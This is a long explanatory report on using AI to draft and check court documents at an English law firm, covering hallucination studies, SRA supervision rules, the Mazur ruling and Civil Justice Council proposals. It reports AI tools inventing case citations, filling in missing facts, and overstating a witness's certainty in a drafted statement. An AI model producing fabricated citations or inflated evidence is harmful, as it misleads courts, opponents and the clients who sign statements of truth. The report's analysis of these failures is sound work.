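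Case law is harder to keep current, because a later judgment may undermine only part of an earlier one. In the Stanford tests that Magesh and colleagues ran in 2024, a LexisNexis tool relied on a US abortion law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Even citators, the specialist databases that track how later cases treat earlier ones, differ on what is still good law. Ambrogi cites a 2018 study of 357 instances in which at least one of three US citators recorded negative treatment, and all three did so in only 53.

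The model may also fill in a missing fact. The joiner uploads an invoice dated 14 April but forgets to say when the work finished, and the draft states that it finished on 14 April. That date is plausible but two weeks too early, so the draft also gives the wrong due date for payment. Better legal sources would not help, because the date is in the joiner's diary. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model is likely to hallucinate when it answers with too few facts. A safer system would leave a visible gap and ask the joiner for the date.

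Finally, the draft may fail to address a defence. In one of the uploaded emails, the café complains that a counter has warped. The particulars do not have to answer every defence in advance, but the café could ask the court to reduce what it owes, and the joiner should know that before paying to start a claim. The draft contains no false statement, so the omission is not a hallucination, and a solicitor who reads only the draft would see nothing wrong.

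The client can make that omission more likely by wrongly telling the system that the café lost its right to complain when it started using the counters. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* says the most worrying outcome for people without lawyers, and probably the most likely, is that a model builds on a user's mistake about the law. A solicitor could correct the mistake during Conclusive's early call with the client, provided the solicitor asks about complaints and the correction reaches the drafting system.

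### How accurate grounded legal AI is

Few tests cover English law. Wood (2026), in *How good are the best large language models in 2026?*, gave 16 models a short exam on English insolvency law, with and without relevant extracts from legislation and cases. With the extracts, the best models consistently scored close to 80 percent. The latest version of Qwen, a Chinese model, did worse than the others without the extracts but just as well with them, which suggests that providing extracts can make up for a model's limited knowledge of English law.

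Wood helped to develop the insolvency chatbot for which the exam was written. A short exam in one field is also weak evidence about civil claims generally. The marks measure completeness as well as truth, so a score of 80 percent does not mean that 20 percent of what the model wrote was false. One question asks whether a friend's promise to invest could save a company from liquidation. The sample answer from Claude 4.6 Opus gives sensible practical advice and names the Insolvency Act 1986, but cites no section of the Act and no case. The mark scheme gives 10 of its 25 points for citing the relevant sections and any relevant case law.

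*The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, an earlier test by Linklaters, covered general models. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 6.4 out of 10, up from 4.4 for the best model in October 2023. Linklaters still advised against using the models for English legal advice without expert supervision. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so the scores are now mainly useful for showing how fast the technology was improving.

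The best-known hallucination rates are also out of date. Magesh and colleagues asked research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters more than 200 questions, and found that the tools hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. The study was valuable because it disproved claims that grounding had eliminated hallucinations, but it tested products from 2024. LLRX calls people who still cite it against today's tools "foolish", and uses the same word for the view that models never hallucinate.

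A more recent study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested three specialist legal products and ChatGPT on about 200 US legal research questions in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions using any resources except generative AI, and other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist products averaged 80 percent for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. The firm's lawyers averaged 71 percent, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

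The specialist products did score higher for the quality of their sources, with 76 percent against 70 for ChatGPT and 68 for the lawyers. This supports Fitzgerald's decision to build a dedicated library, though the advantage was modest. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer depended on context or judgement. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, which may have inflated the results, and Vals AI had a customer relationship with at least one of them.

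Zhao and colleagues checked individual claims in answers to 532 questions about Canadian case law and found that between 8 and 29 percent lacked support in the retrieved documents. In the answers they examined by hand, about 40 percent of the unsupported claims involved hallucination or misapplied law. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of unsupported claims overstates how often the systems were wrong.

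Das and colleagues tested eight grounded systems on 317 questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil code. The best overall, GPT-5 with keyword search, made at least one unsupported claim in 20 percent of its GDPR answers and 8 percent of its civil code answers. Most of the flawed civil code answers contained only one. On separate questions written by a legal expert, its rates rose to 23 percent for the GDPR and 34 percent for the civil code. An older model, GPT-4, did better on those questions when paired with search by meaning, so the ranking of systems seems to depend on the questions. On the GDPR, 31 percent of the GPT-5 system's answers to questions with a false premise contained an unsupported claim, compared with 16 percent for general research questions.

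Longer drafts are also more likely to contain an unsupported statement, even when the error rate per statement is low. In the main GDPR test, only 1.5 percent of that system's claims lacked support, but its answers contained about 18 claims each, so 20 percent of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. If a pleading made 40 statements and each had an independent 1.5 percent chance of being unsupported, about 45 percent of pleadings would contain at least one statement for a solicitor to correct.

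Conclusive's own rate could be much lower. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and a frontier model from late 2026 should make fewer mistakes on the same questions. But all of these tests asked legal questions. None required a system to draft particulars of claim from a client's disorganised papers, a task that gives it more opportunities to miss or invent a fact.

### The firm's 152-issue test

The only performance figure in the launch coverage comes from Fitzgerald, who told Legal Futures that the system picked up all but one of 152 issues planted in a document, a detection rate of 99.3 percent. If the issues were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 0.02 percent (one issue in 6,000) to 3.6 percent (one in 28).

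Issues planted in one document are unlikely to be independent. If 30 of them were wrong dates, a system that could spot one would probably spot most of the others, so the firm would learn little more from all 30 than from a few. With 15 independent issues and one miss, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 32 percent. Without a list of the 152 issues, no one outside the firm can tell how much evidence they provide.

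The firm also has not reported false alarms, meaning how many correct passages its system flagged. A system that flagged every sentence would find all 152 issues and be useless. In a document with 200 statements, four of them wrong, a checker that found all four errors but also flagged 10 percent of the correct statements would produce about 20 false alarms. Five out of six warnings would be mistaken, and a busy solicitor might start to dismiss them.

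Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because someone has to think of them first and is likely to choose common errors that the system already looks for. The wrong interest provision in the joiner's claim is harder to find, because the paragraph reads well and only someone who knows that a better provision exists would notice the mistake. The firm has not said who chose the issues, whether its developers had used the document before, or which issue the system missed. The last of these matters because missing an expired time limit would be much more serious than missing a misspelt name.

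This test mainly measured how well the system checks documents. It is reasonable evidence that the system can find many problems in a document, which is useful for the firm's review service. It provides very little evidence about whether the system writes good first drafts, and none about whether there is "no room" for hallucinations, because a system that finds 151 of someone else's mistakes could still make its own.

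### A better test

A useful test of drafting would use real closed cases, with the clients' permission and the names removed. Sixty cases would be reasonable for a small firm, and they should cover the debt, contract and property disputes it handles. The system would receive only what the client originally supplied, including irrelevant emails and mistaken beliefs about the law. Some files should lack an important date, some should contain a complaint from the other side, and some should depend on law that changed recently. The developers should not have seen any of the files.

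For each case, the firm would collect three drafts: one from its full system, one from the same frontier model without the document engine, and one from a solicitor working without AI. Comparing the first two would show whether the engine improves the draft. All three would have to be first drafts, since a solicitor's corrections would hide the AI's errors.

Two litigation solicitors from outside the firm would mark the drafts without knowing which was which. They would check every statement against the client's papers and every legal point against its source, then list anything the draft wrongly left out. They would also grade each error by severity, from cosmetic slips to mistakes likely to lose the claim.

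The checking software needs a separate test, using documents with naturally occurring errors and documents with no errors. The firm should report misses and false alarms together. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 percent, the firm would need the software to catch all of about 300 independent errors, which should come from many documents. The firm would need to repeat both tests whenever it changed the model or substantially changed the library, because an update that fixes one kind of error can introduce another.

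## Checking the draft and answering for it

Fitzgerald promises that nothing leaves Conclusive Legal until a solicitor has checked it. According to Dino, a disputes solicitor reviews, corrects and approves each document after the software's first pass. Fitzgerald told Legal Futures that solicitors now had to "go through it meticulously, check everything" and make sure the client could put the result into practice. No one has reported what the solicitor looks at in each document, so the check could be anything from a quick read to several hours' work.

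### What a proper check covers

In the invented example of the joiner's £18,400 claim against the café, the solicitor should check the facts first, reading the client's papers before the draft. Nothing in the draft shows that the AI got the completion date wrong, so the solicitor will find the mistake only by asking for a diary entry or a signed delivery note. The wrong date would start the interest two weeks early and overstate the claim by about £83. The sum is small, but the joiner has to sign a statement of truth, a declaration that the signer believes the facts in the document, and the café's lawyer would want to point out the error.

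The solicitor then checks the authorities. In its warning notice on AI, the SRA tells solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. Looking up the case name in a database covers only part of that. The solicitor has to read the judgment in *Hoenig v Isaacs* to discover that it allows the café a deduction for defects. Solicitors must also tell the court about relevant cases and legislation they know of that are likely to affect the outcome, so they need to think about law that the AI left out, including law that hurts the client.

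The solicitor then checks that the claim is legally complete. To recover an unpaid price, the joiner has to show that there was a contract, that the joiner did the work, that payment fell due and that the café did not pay. If the draft omits one of these, the café can ask the court to throw the claim out.

Court rules are the easiest part to automate, because software can work through them as a list. Particulars that claim interest must give the legal basis, the rate, the start date and the daily amount, which is £5.92 here. The joiner should also attach a copy of the written contract.

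Finally, the solicitor decides whether to send the document at all. The café has complained about a warped counter and might pay in full if the joiner replaced it. The café might also be close to insolvency, in which case the joiner could win and collect nothing. The solicitor cannot judge either point from the draft alone, so this part of the check depends on the earlier call with the client.

### The *Mazur* litigation

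Conduct of litigation is a reserved activity, but paralegals with no authorisation often type law firms' claim forms. For six months in 2025 and 2026, it looked as though many of them might be committing a crime.

The case began when Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, hired another firm, GBS, to recover unpaid fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart. GBS's head of commercial litigation signed and filed the claim without holding a practising certificate, as Hodge Jones & Allen's *A Year Of Litigation About ‘Conduct of Litigation’* explains. Mazur and Stuart argued that he had unlawfully conducted litigation and that the proceedings were therefore void.

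The dispute reached the High Court in September 2025. Mr Justice Sheldon held that an unauthorised person could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation, but could not conduct it personally, even under a solicitor's supervision. The SRA and the Law Society had argued for this distinction. An unauthorised person who conducted litigation would commit an offence and a contempt of court, unless they could show that they did not know, and could not have been expected to know, that they were committing an offence. The ruling alarmed law firms and law centres, which rely heavily on supervised caseworkers.

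The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX), the body through which Fitzgerald first qualified, took the case to the Court of Appeal and won on 31 March 2026. According to the official summary of *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), the decision depended on the meaning of "carry on the conduct of litigation". The judges took "conduct of litigation" to mean the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and "carry on" to mean directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. So when a paralegal issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf, it is the solicitor who carries on the conduct of litigation. The judges also relied on the fact that solicitors had delegated such work since at least the nineteenth century. In their view, Parliament had not meant to change the position significantly in 2007.

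Delegation is lawful only if the solicitor keeps responsibility for the work and puts proper management, supervision and control in place. The control required depends on the work. Sometimes the solicitor must approve each step in advance, but for routine work, regular meetings and reviewing a sample of the files may be enough. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Unpicking the Mazur muddle* (2026), this was a clear defeat for the SRA and the Law Society, which had argued that a solicitor must specifically approve an unauthorised person's actions.

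Supervision that exists only on paper is not enough. Lady Justice Andrews said the question was whether the unauthorised person was "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If not, the unauthorised person commits an offence. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) argues that the solicitor who failed to supervise would also commit one, but Andrews mentions only the unauthorised person in the passage it quotes.

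The judges gave no full list of what counts as conducting litigation, but issuing a claim does, as do formal steps such as serving a statement of case on the other side. The parties largely agreed that work before a claim, legal advice, letters to the opponent, gathering evidence and instructing experts probably do not count as conducting litigation. Much of what Conclusive's AI drafts, starting with the letter before claim, therefore probably falls outside the reserved activity, although the SRA's general rules on competence and supervision still apply to it.

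### Applying *Mazur* to software

*Mazur* was about people, and the official summary does not mention software. Any extension to AI is an inference.

The offence applies to a person, and the SRA notes in its warning notice that AI has no separate legal personality, so an AI system cannot be carrying on the litigation. The question is then whether an authorised person directed the work and took responsibility for it. A Conclusive solicitor who reads the particulars of claim, corrects them and decides to file them would comfortably meet that test.

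A system that filed claims automatically while a solicitor checked a monthly sample would be a harder case. The Court of Appeal accepted sampling for routine work, but it was considering staff who attend meetings and can say that a file looks odd. Software refers unusual cases to a solicitor only if someone has built it to recognise them.

People can conduct their own cases, but the Court of Appeal confirmed that they cannot have an unauthorised person do it for them. By the same reasoning, an unregulated AI company that took responsibility for issuing its customers' claims could be breaking the law, because no solicitor would be in charge.

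The SRA's supervision guidance, *Effective supervision*, revised on 12 June 2026, includes two short paragraphs on AI. The SRA tells firms to consider how to supervise AI-generated work effectively in practice. Firms must put the output through appropriate human review and keep an authorised individual ultimately responsible. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that firms may use AI tools "to support supervision". But the SRA's text is about people supervising AI, so a firm should not treat it as permission to replace the solicitor with a second AI system.

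### What the SRA expects of a supervisor

The rest of the guidance was written for human staff, but a firm that treats its AI as a junior lawyer can learn a lot from it. A supervisor must see enough work to be satisfied with its overall quality. For standardised, low-risk work, a small sample may be enough, provided it includes files the junior did not ask the supervisor to look at. For an AI system, the equivalent would be drafts that the checking software had passed.

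Riskier work needs more supervision. In one of the SRA's fictional case studies, a firm handles so much high-risk work that supervisors check only a small sample. The SRA would not accept this, and says a firm with that business model should pay for enough supervision. In another, a solicitor with a full caseload looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months, which the SRA also considers ineffective. Conclusive could have the same problem if its AI produced work faster than its three solicitors could check it.

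The case study closest to Conclusive's position involves a conveyancing firm and no AI. The firm gives six paralegals a detailed template for advising on a developer's leases. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the supervising partner never properly checks the outgoing advice. The firm gives clients wrong advice for more than five years and is fined £15,000. An outdated source in Conclusive's document engine could cause the same harm by repeating one error in every draft until a solicitor compared the draft with the current law.

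The SRA also expects supervision of everyone who delivers legal services, including partners and consultants. Conclusive therefore needs some way of overseeing Renwick and Ahmad, and someone should check the drafts that Fitzgerald approves herself. Firms must be able to produce evidence of these arrangements. In a *Law Society Gazette* article on *Mazur*, Vicky Lankester reports that the Law Society wants firms' records to show that authorised people kept responsibility for delegated work. For an AI-based firm, a good record would include the original AI draft, the solicitor's corrections, the solicitor's name and the time spent, all of which a client suing for negligence would want to see.

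The Law Society said in October 2026 that solicitors are accountable when they use AI and must keep up their professional competence, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

The SRA also wants to add AI to its statement of solicitor competence, which sets out what solicitors must be able to do. Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) describes the proposals, which the SRA published for consultation on 8 October. Solicitors doing legal research would have to check AI output against "primary resources", which in practice means the legislation or judgment itself. A new section on supervision would cover overseeing the use of technology. The SRA tests aspiring solicitors against this statement, so the changes could eventually affect its exams.

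### What courts do about fake citations

The leading case is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two sets of lawyers together. In a housing case against Haringey council, a trainee barrister and a law centre had cited five cases that did not exist. An earlier judge had called their behaviour improper, unreasonable and negligent and made them pay wasted costs (costs caused by their own misconduct), according to Legal Futures' *Court issues stark warning to lawyers over AI-generated fake cases*. The barrister and the law centre's solicitor were also referred to their regulators.

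The other case is closer to Conclusive's document review service. Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank for about £90 million. He and his solicitor cited 45 authorities in their witness statements, and 18 were fictitious, according to *AI fabricated citations and the legal profession* from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL). Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor used it without checking. Conclusive invites clients to send in documents they wrote with AI, so its solicitors need to treat every citation from a client as unverified.

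Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the *Ayinde* judgment, warned that in future cases the court would ask whether a firm's leaders had done enough to prevent such errors. She also said that referral to a regulator is likely to be appropriate when a lawyer puts false citations before a court, whether or not AI produced them.

Large firms with several layers of supervision have had the same problem. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) began in the High Court as an application to transfer a group of insolvency cases. Judges almost always decide such applications without a hearing, but the judge called one because Pinsent Masons had made misleading statements in two letters to the court. The UK Human Rights Blog traces the problem to a junior solicitor whose AI research produced false text for an insolvency rule. The firm then used AI again to write its letter of explanation, which was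 also wrong.

The judge said the junior had "almost entirely outsourced the thinking process" to AI, the Law Gazette reports, and found that another solicitor and a partner had failed to supervise properly. He meant the ruling as a public admonishment of the firm and its senior lawyers. Pinsent Masons apologised and referred itself to the SRA. The errors were in letters, which a busy firm might check less carefully than a pleading.

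A month earlier, Judge Grimshaw had dealt with false citations in *Mrs Sabrena Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026) in the County Court at Dudley. A solicitor had signed a statement of truth on one of the documents, although the simplest checks would have exposed the problem. The judge called this "inexcusable" and referred solicitors to the SRA. But Legal Futures' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA for fake AI-generated cases* reports that he decided contempt proceedings would be disproportionate, because the evidence did not suggest that anyone had deliberately misled the court and negligence alone was not enough.

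In an immigration decision published in 2026, Upper Tribunal Judge Fiona Lindsley held that solicitors who delegate work remain responsible for supervising it and for its accuracy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations*. The tribunal also said that pasting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT puts them in the public domain. A solicitor who asks a public chatbot to check a draft could therefore breach the client's confidentiality.

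Sometimes the firm pays instead of the named solicitor. Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases* describes a claim involving Birmingham City University in which administrative staff at the firm Gordon & Thompson put fake cases before the court. The judge made a wasted costs order against the firm and chose not to refer the solicitor separately. A firm that promises a solicitor's check should make it impossible for anyone to file a document before that check.

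These cases overrepresent errors that are easy to detect. An opponent or judge can prove in minutes that a cited case does not exist, but if a draft overlooks a good argument, the client may lose and never find out why.

### Why checkers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A checker may accept a false statement because the machine produced it, or overlook a point because the machine left it out. Fluent drafts make both errors more likely, because the reader can no longer rely on clumsy writing as a sign that the author did not understand the subject.

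Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the doctors who saw unaltered recommendations.

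The gap probably overstates automation bias. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so some of the difference may come from the other group lacking good advice on three of them rather than being misled. Still, bad advice was associated with worse diagnoses even though the doctors knew that AI makes mistakes and had training in spotting them.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), law students completed six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, a grounded legal tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Work done with o1-preview contained more hallucinations than work done without AI, so the students did not catch them all. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as work done without AI. That is encouraging for Conclusive, whose system is also grounded, but students are not experienced litigators and both tools are now old.

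Neither experiment measured how many errors a practising solicitor catches in an AI-written court document. Fitzgerald's figure of 151 out of 152 planted issues does not either, because the software found those issues. Conclusive could measure this by planting errors in some drafts before its solicitors review them, and removing any they miss before the documents go out. It could also reduce the bias by having solicitors note the key dates, sums and weaknesses from the client's papers before they open the draft.

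### Illustration: four errors and a good checker

Suppose every AI draft contains four errors and the solicitor catches 90 percent of them. On average, 40 errors will remain in every 100 drafts. If the solicitor is equally likely to catch each error, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, about 34 of those 100 drafts will leave the firm with at least one error.

Better AI would help only if the solicitor stayed alert. If the system improved to one error per draft, but the solicitor relaxed and caught only 60 percent of errors, an average of 0.4 errors per draft would still get through. Running checking software first could also help less than expected. If the software removed two of the four errors, the remaining two would probably be the subtle ones, and the solicitor might catch fewer than 90 percent of those.

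### Illustration: how much time £295 buys

Conclusive's £295 review covers up to ten pages. At an assumed rate of £300 an hour, that pays for 59 minutes of a solicitor's time. The client call takes 15 of those minutes, which leaves 44, or just over four minutes a page for a ten-page document.

That is enough time to read ten pages carefully and correct ordinary mistakes, but it is tight if the solicitor also has to compare the document with a folder of emails and open a dozen judgments. Reviews of court and pre-action documents start at £595, which at the same rate would leave 104 minutes after the call.

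The real figures could be higher or lower. The fee also has to cover insurance, software and other overheads, which reduces the time available. But £300 an hour is an assumed charging rate, and a solicitor's time may cost the firm much less. At £150 an hour, £295 would pay for almost two hours.

### Is checking every document worth it?

Philip Young, Garfield's founder, thinks the case for human checking is getting weaker. A lawyer still checks every document that a language model helped to create. Young told Thomas that the lawyer rarely needs to change anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

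He could be right about simple documents. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 drafts contain an error, and a bored checker fixes six of them but introduces a new error into 1 percent of the 990 correct drafts. The checker would spoil about ten drafts while fixing six, so the firm would do better without the check. A conventional rule-based system also has overall control of Garfield's process, which gives the language model fewer opportunities to make mistakes.

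Young has published no figures showing that Garfield has reached this point, and he has a commercial interest in removing an expensive step. A low rate of corrections could mean that the drafts are very good or that the lawyer has stopped reading them properly. Planting errors in some drafts would help to show which explanation is right.

The value of the claim matters at least as much as the error rate. At £300 an hour, 44 minutes of checking costs £220. If only the joiner's £18,400 were at stake, the check would pay for itself by cutting the chance of losing the claim by 1.2 percentage points. For a £500 debt, it would have to cut that chance by 44 percentage points, which is hardly plausible for a standard letter. Larger claims also tend to involve more disputed facts and more law, so a solicitor is more likely to find something worth changing. Garfield's small debts and Conclusive's claims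 of up to £100,000 may therefore justify different amounts of checking.

The calculation leaves out the harm an error can do to other people. A fake case wastes the judge's and the opponent's time, and can lead to a wasted costs order against the solicitor or a referral to the SRA. Those risks make it worthwhile to fully check anything that goes to court, even when the claim is small.

Conclusive might eventually be justified in checking only a sample of its routine letters, but it would first need a record of what its solicitors correct. Sampling would be reckless if they had made important changes to 200 of the last 1,000 payment reminders. If they had made such changes to only two, and had reliably caught errors planted to test them over the same period, sampling could be reasonable and might well satisfy the SRA. Conclusive would have to stop telling clients that a solicitor checks everything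 if it began sampling.

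## Taking a claim from the first letter to trial

How much AI can draft depends on the stage the claim has reached. Suppose a refrigeration company builds a cold room for a food wholesaler for £84,000. The wholesaler pays £24,000 in advance but refuses to pay the other £60,000, saying the room gets too warm. The refrigeration company hires Conclusive Legal to sue. A claim of this size would normally go on the intermediate track. It would start in the County Court, because the High Court takes ordinary money claims only if they are worth more than £100,000.

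On the day the work finished, the supplier's fitter emailed the office to say that a door seal looked loose and that he would come back to fix it. He never did, and the office forgot about the email.

### The letter before claim

The letter before claim has to explain briefly what happened, why the wholesaler owes the money and how the supplier worked out the sum. The supplier should allow a reasonable time for a reply, which is 14 days in a simple dispute and up to three months in a very complex one. If the wholesaler were a sole trader instead of a company, a separate procedure for debts would apply, with 30 days to reply, so a letter based on a template for companies would give the wrong deadline.

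AI can write nearly all of this letter from the contract, the invoices and the client's answers. The solicitor has to decide whom to sue, since the company named on an invoice may not be the one that signed the contract. The solicitor also has to decide whether the defendant can pay, and should question anything the papers do not support. If the AI writes that the supplier finished the room "without defects", the claim may cause no trouble for months, but the wholesaler's lawyer can read it to the supplier's director at trial.

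### The claim form and particulars

The claim form names the parties and the sum claimed. Once the court has issued it, the supplier has four months to serve it, which means formally delivering it to the wholesaler. The particulars go with the claim form or follow within 14 days. A supplier who misses the four-month deadline usually has to start again and pay another court fee. That would be inconvenient and expensive here, but a claimant whose six-year time limit for contract claims ran out in the meantime could lose the claim altogether.

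AI can draft both documents, and ordinary software can calculate the deadlines if someone enters the right dates. The solicitor's main decision is what to say about the temperature. If the particulars state that the room has always worked perfectly, the supplier will have to prove it. A more careful version says only that the supplier completed the work and that payment is due. If the particulars show no legal basis for the claim, the judge can strike it out, though judges often let the claimant correct the document and pay for the wasted work instead.

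No court rule requires Conclusive to disclose that AI wrote the first draft. The Civil Justice Council, which advises the judiciary and rule-makers on civil procedure, has considered whether one should. Its working group of judges, lawyers and an academic published an interim report in February 2026 and a final report on 29 October. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the final report makes 15 recommendations. The main ones vary by type of document.

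| Document | Position now | Council's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Particulars, defence and written arguments | No AI declaration; the lawyer is responsible for accuracy | No AI declaration |
| Statement that a solicitor prepares and signs, for example to ask for more time | No AI declaration | No new rule, unless the solicitor is a witness of fact |
| Statement of a witness of fact | In the witness's own words if practicable; no AI declaration | Witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
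| Expert's report | Expert owes a duty to the court; no AI declaration | Expert declares any AI use that generated or influenced the substance |
| Disclosure of documents | No AI declaration | Possible guidance, depending on a separate review |

The recommendations are not binding. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would first have to draft a practice direction, a set of detailed instructions that supplements the court rules. But a claim that starts in December 2026 may not reach witness statements for a year, so its witnesses might have to make a declaration that is not currently required.

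The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), gives the reasons for having no special rule on AI use in lawyers' documents. Lawyers already have professional duties not to mislead the court, so the working group thought it was enough for the document to name the lawyer responsible. It feared that a declaration of AI use would lead to more questions and delay, and expected AI to become so common in legal software that people would struggle to say where they had used it. The group knew that Garfield's system produces particulars of claim, but still saw no need for a special rule.

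Some foreign courts have decided otherwise. The interim report cites a federal court in northern Texas, where lawyers who use generative AI to help prepare a brief must disclose this on its first page. Such a notice might prompt the other side to check the citations, but if nearly every brief carried one, the notices would soon stop helping anyone decide which briefs to check. Most respondents to the Council's consultation seem to have agreed with the working group. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* describes a strong consensus that existing professional duties were sufficient for these documents.

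The Council also rejected a general duty for lawyers to name their AI tools. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) adds that parties would not need the court's permission to use AI.

Conclusive sells a starter pack containing a letter before claim, two follow-up letters, a claim form and particulars, and the Council's proposals would not limit any of them. The position is less certain for clients who buy a review and then file the document themselves, because the working group was not asked to consider litigants in person. It recommended urgent work on guidance for them.

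### The defence

The wholesaler has 14 days from service of the particulars to file a defence, or 28 if it first files a form acknowledging the claim. If it does neither in time, the supplier can ask for judgment without a trial. The court could later cancel that judgment if the wholesaler showed it had a real prospect of defending the claim.

In this example, the wholesaler files a defence saying the room never held its temperature, and counterclaims £15,000 for spoiled stock. AI can summarise the defence, compare it with the particulars of claim paragraph by paragraph and draft a response, but the solicitor must decide what to admit. Asking the fitter about the door now may reveal the email, and the supplier could then offer to pay for a new seal before spending much more on the case.

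The supplier normally has 14 days to file a defence to the counterclaim. A client who thinks of the case as "our claim" may miss this deadline, and the wholesaler could then get default judgment on the counterclaim. A solicitor handling the whole case should catch this, but a client who bought only the starter pack may have no one tracking deadlines.

### Allocation and directions

Before allocation, both sides complete a directions questionnaire covering their witnesses, the experts they want, the likely length of the trial and their views on settlement. The judge uses the answers to set a timetable, known as directions.

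AI can fill in much of the questionnaire from the file, but the supplier's solicitor has to plan the case, deciding that it needs the fitter, the project manager and a refrigeration engineer, and that three days are enough to hear them. If the solicitor leaves out the engineer, the judge may refuse to allow one later, and the supplier would have to answer a technical complaint without an engineer's evidence.

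The questionnaire is also easy to neglect because it looks like routine paperwork. In a County Court money claim, a party who misses the deadline gets one more notice and seven days to comply. If the party still does not file the questionnaire, the court automatically strikes out their case.

### Mediation and settlement

The parties can settle at any time, and the court can order them to try mediation, in which a neutral person helps them negotiate. A party who unreasonably refuses mediation may have to pay extra costs, even if they win the case.

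AI can draft a settlement agreement and a summary for the mediator, but the solicitor has to judge what the claim is worth. Suppose the solicitor sees a 70 percent chance that the supplier wins the full £60,000, and a 30 percent chance that the judge deducts £5,000 for repairs and £15,000 for the stock. Ignoring costs and delay, the claim is worth £54,000 on average. If the wholesaler offers £50,000, the supplier might reasonably refuse.

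A mistake in drafting the settlement agreement may go unnoticed until the case seems to be over. For example, if the agreement settles the supplier's claim but doesn't mention the wholesaler's £15,000 counterclaim, the wholesaler could still be free to pursue it.

### Disclosure

Each side must normally make a reasonable search for relevant documents and list them, including those that harm its own case. The other side can then inspect them, except for privileged documents such as confidential legal advice. So the supplier must disclose the fitter's email.

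Reviewing documents for disclosure is one of the best uses of AI in a claim. Suppose the supplier has 3,000 emails about the job. A keyword search for "defect" or "fault" would miss a message saying that a seal looks loose, but a language model that reads every email could recognise what it means. English courts have accepted software that helps lawyers sort documents since the High Court's 2016 decision in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB*. When the Civil Justice Council wrote its interim report, it knew of no dispute over AI in disclosure that had needed a judge. But it pointed out that people test such a system at the start and may not look at all of its final output.

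The solicitor must decide where to search and which documents are privileged, and must tell the client not to delete the email. Even excellent software will not find the message if the fitter sent it from his phone and the supplier searches only the office's shared folder.

Perhaps the fitter also copied in the wholesaler's warehouse manager. The email then appears on the wholesaler's list but not on the supplier's, which makes the supplier look careless or dishonest. The solicitor might now put the chance of a full win at 40 percent. On the same assumptions as before, the claim is worth £48,000, which is less than the £50,000 the supplier refused at mediation.

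### Witness statements

The fitter and the project manager each need a written statement, which the judge treats as their main evidence. They then attend the trial, where the other side's lawyer cross-examines them. If the supplier serves a statement late, the witness can give evidence only with the court's permission.

Drafting a witness statement with AI is dangerous because the model can make the witness sound more certain than he is. Suppose the fitter tells the solicitor, "I think it said about three degrees. I didn't stay long." A model asked for a professional statement might write that the room maintained a temperature of 3°C throughout testing. The fitter skims it and signs. At trial the wholesaler's lawyer asks how long he watched the gauge, and he says ten minutes. The judge may then doubt the rest of his statement, including the parts he remembers well.

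The rules already require witness statements to be in the witness's own words if practicable. The interim report quotes the White Book, a leading commentary on the court rules, which says this "generally appears to preclude any use of generative AI in drafting them". This is the commentary's interpretation, and no rule mentions AI.

The Council's proposal would require witnesses of fact to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). The working group wanted to protect the integrity of the evidence and said it was concerned with the result of using AI, regardless of the tool. The interim version would have required the lawyer to give the declaration in most County Court cases, and would have expressly covered rephrasing.

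Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that responses were divided on whether a declaration was necessary, and that the working group itself asked whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination were already enough. The objection has some merit, because a solicitor who improves the fitter's evidence by hand does the same harm and would not have to declare it. But cross-examination works best when the lawyer knows what to ask, and a witness who has to sign a specific declaration is more likely to mention the chatbot beforehand.

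"Influenced" is also hard to apply. Correcting a spelling mistake plainly does not affect the substance and inventing a temperature reading does, but moving the fitter's doubts to the end of a paragraph, or changing "I think" to "I recall", might or might not. At the interim stage, Pinsent Masons' *Consultation opens over AI use in English litigation* quoted an expert who called for precision, and the published wording still leaves much for judges to decide.

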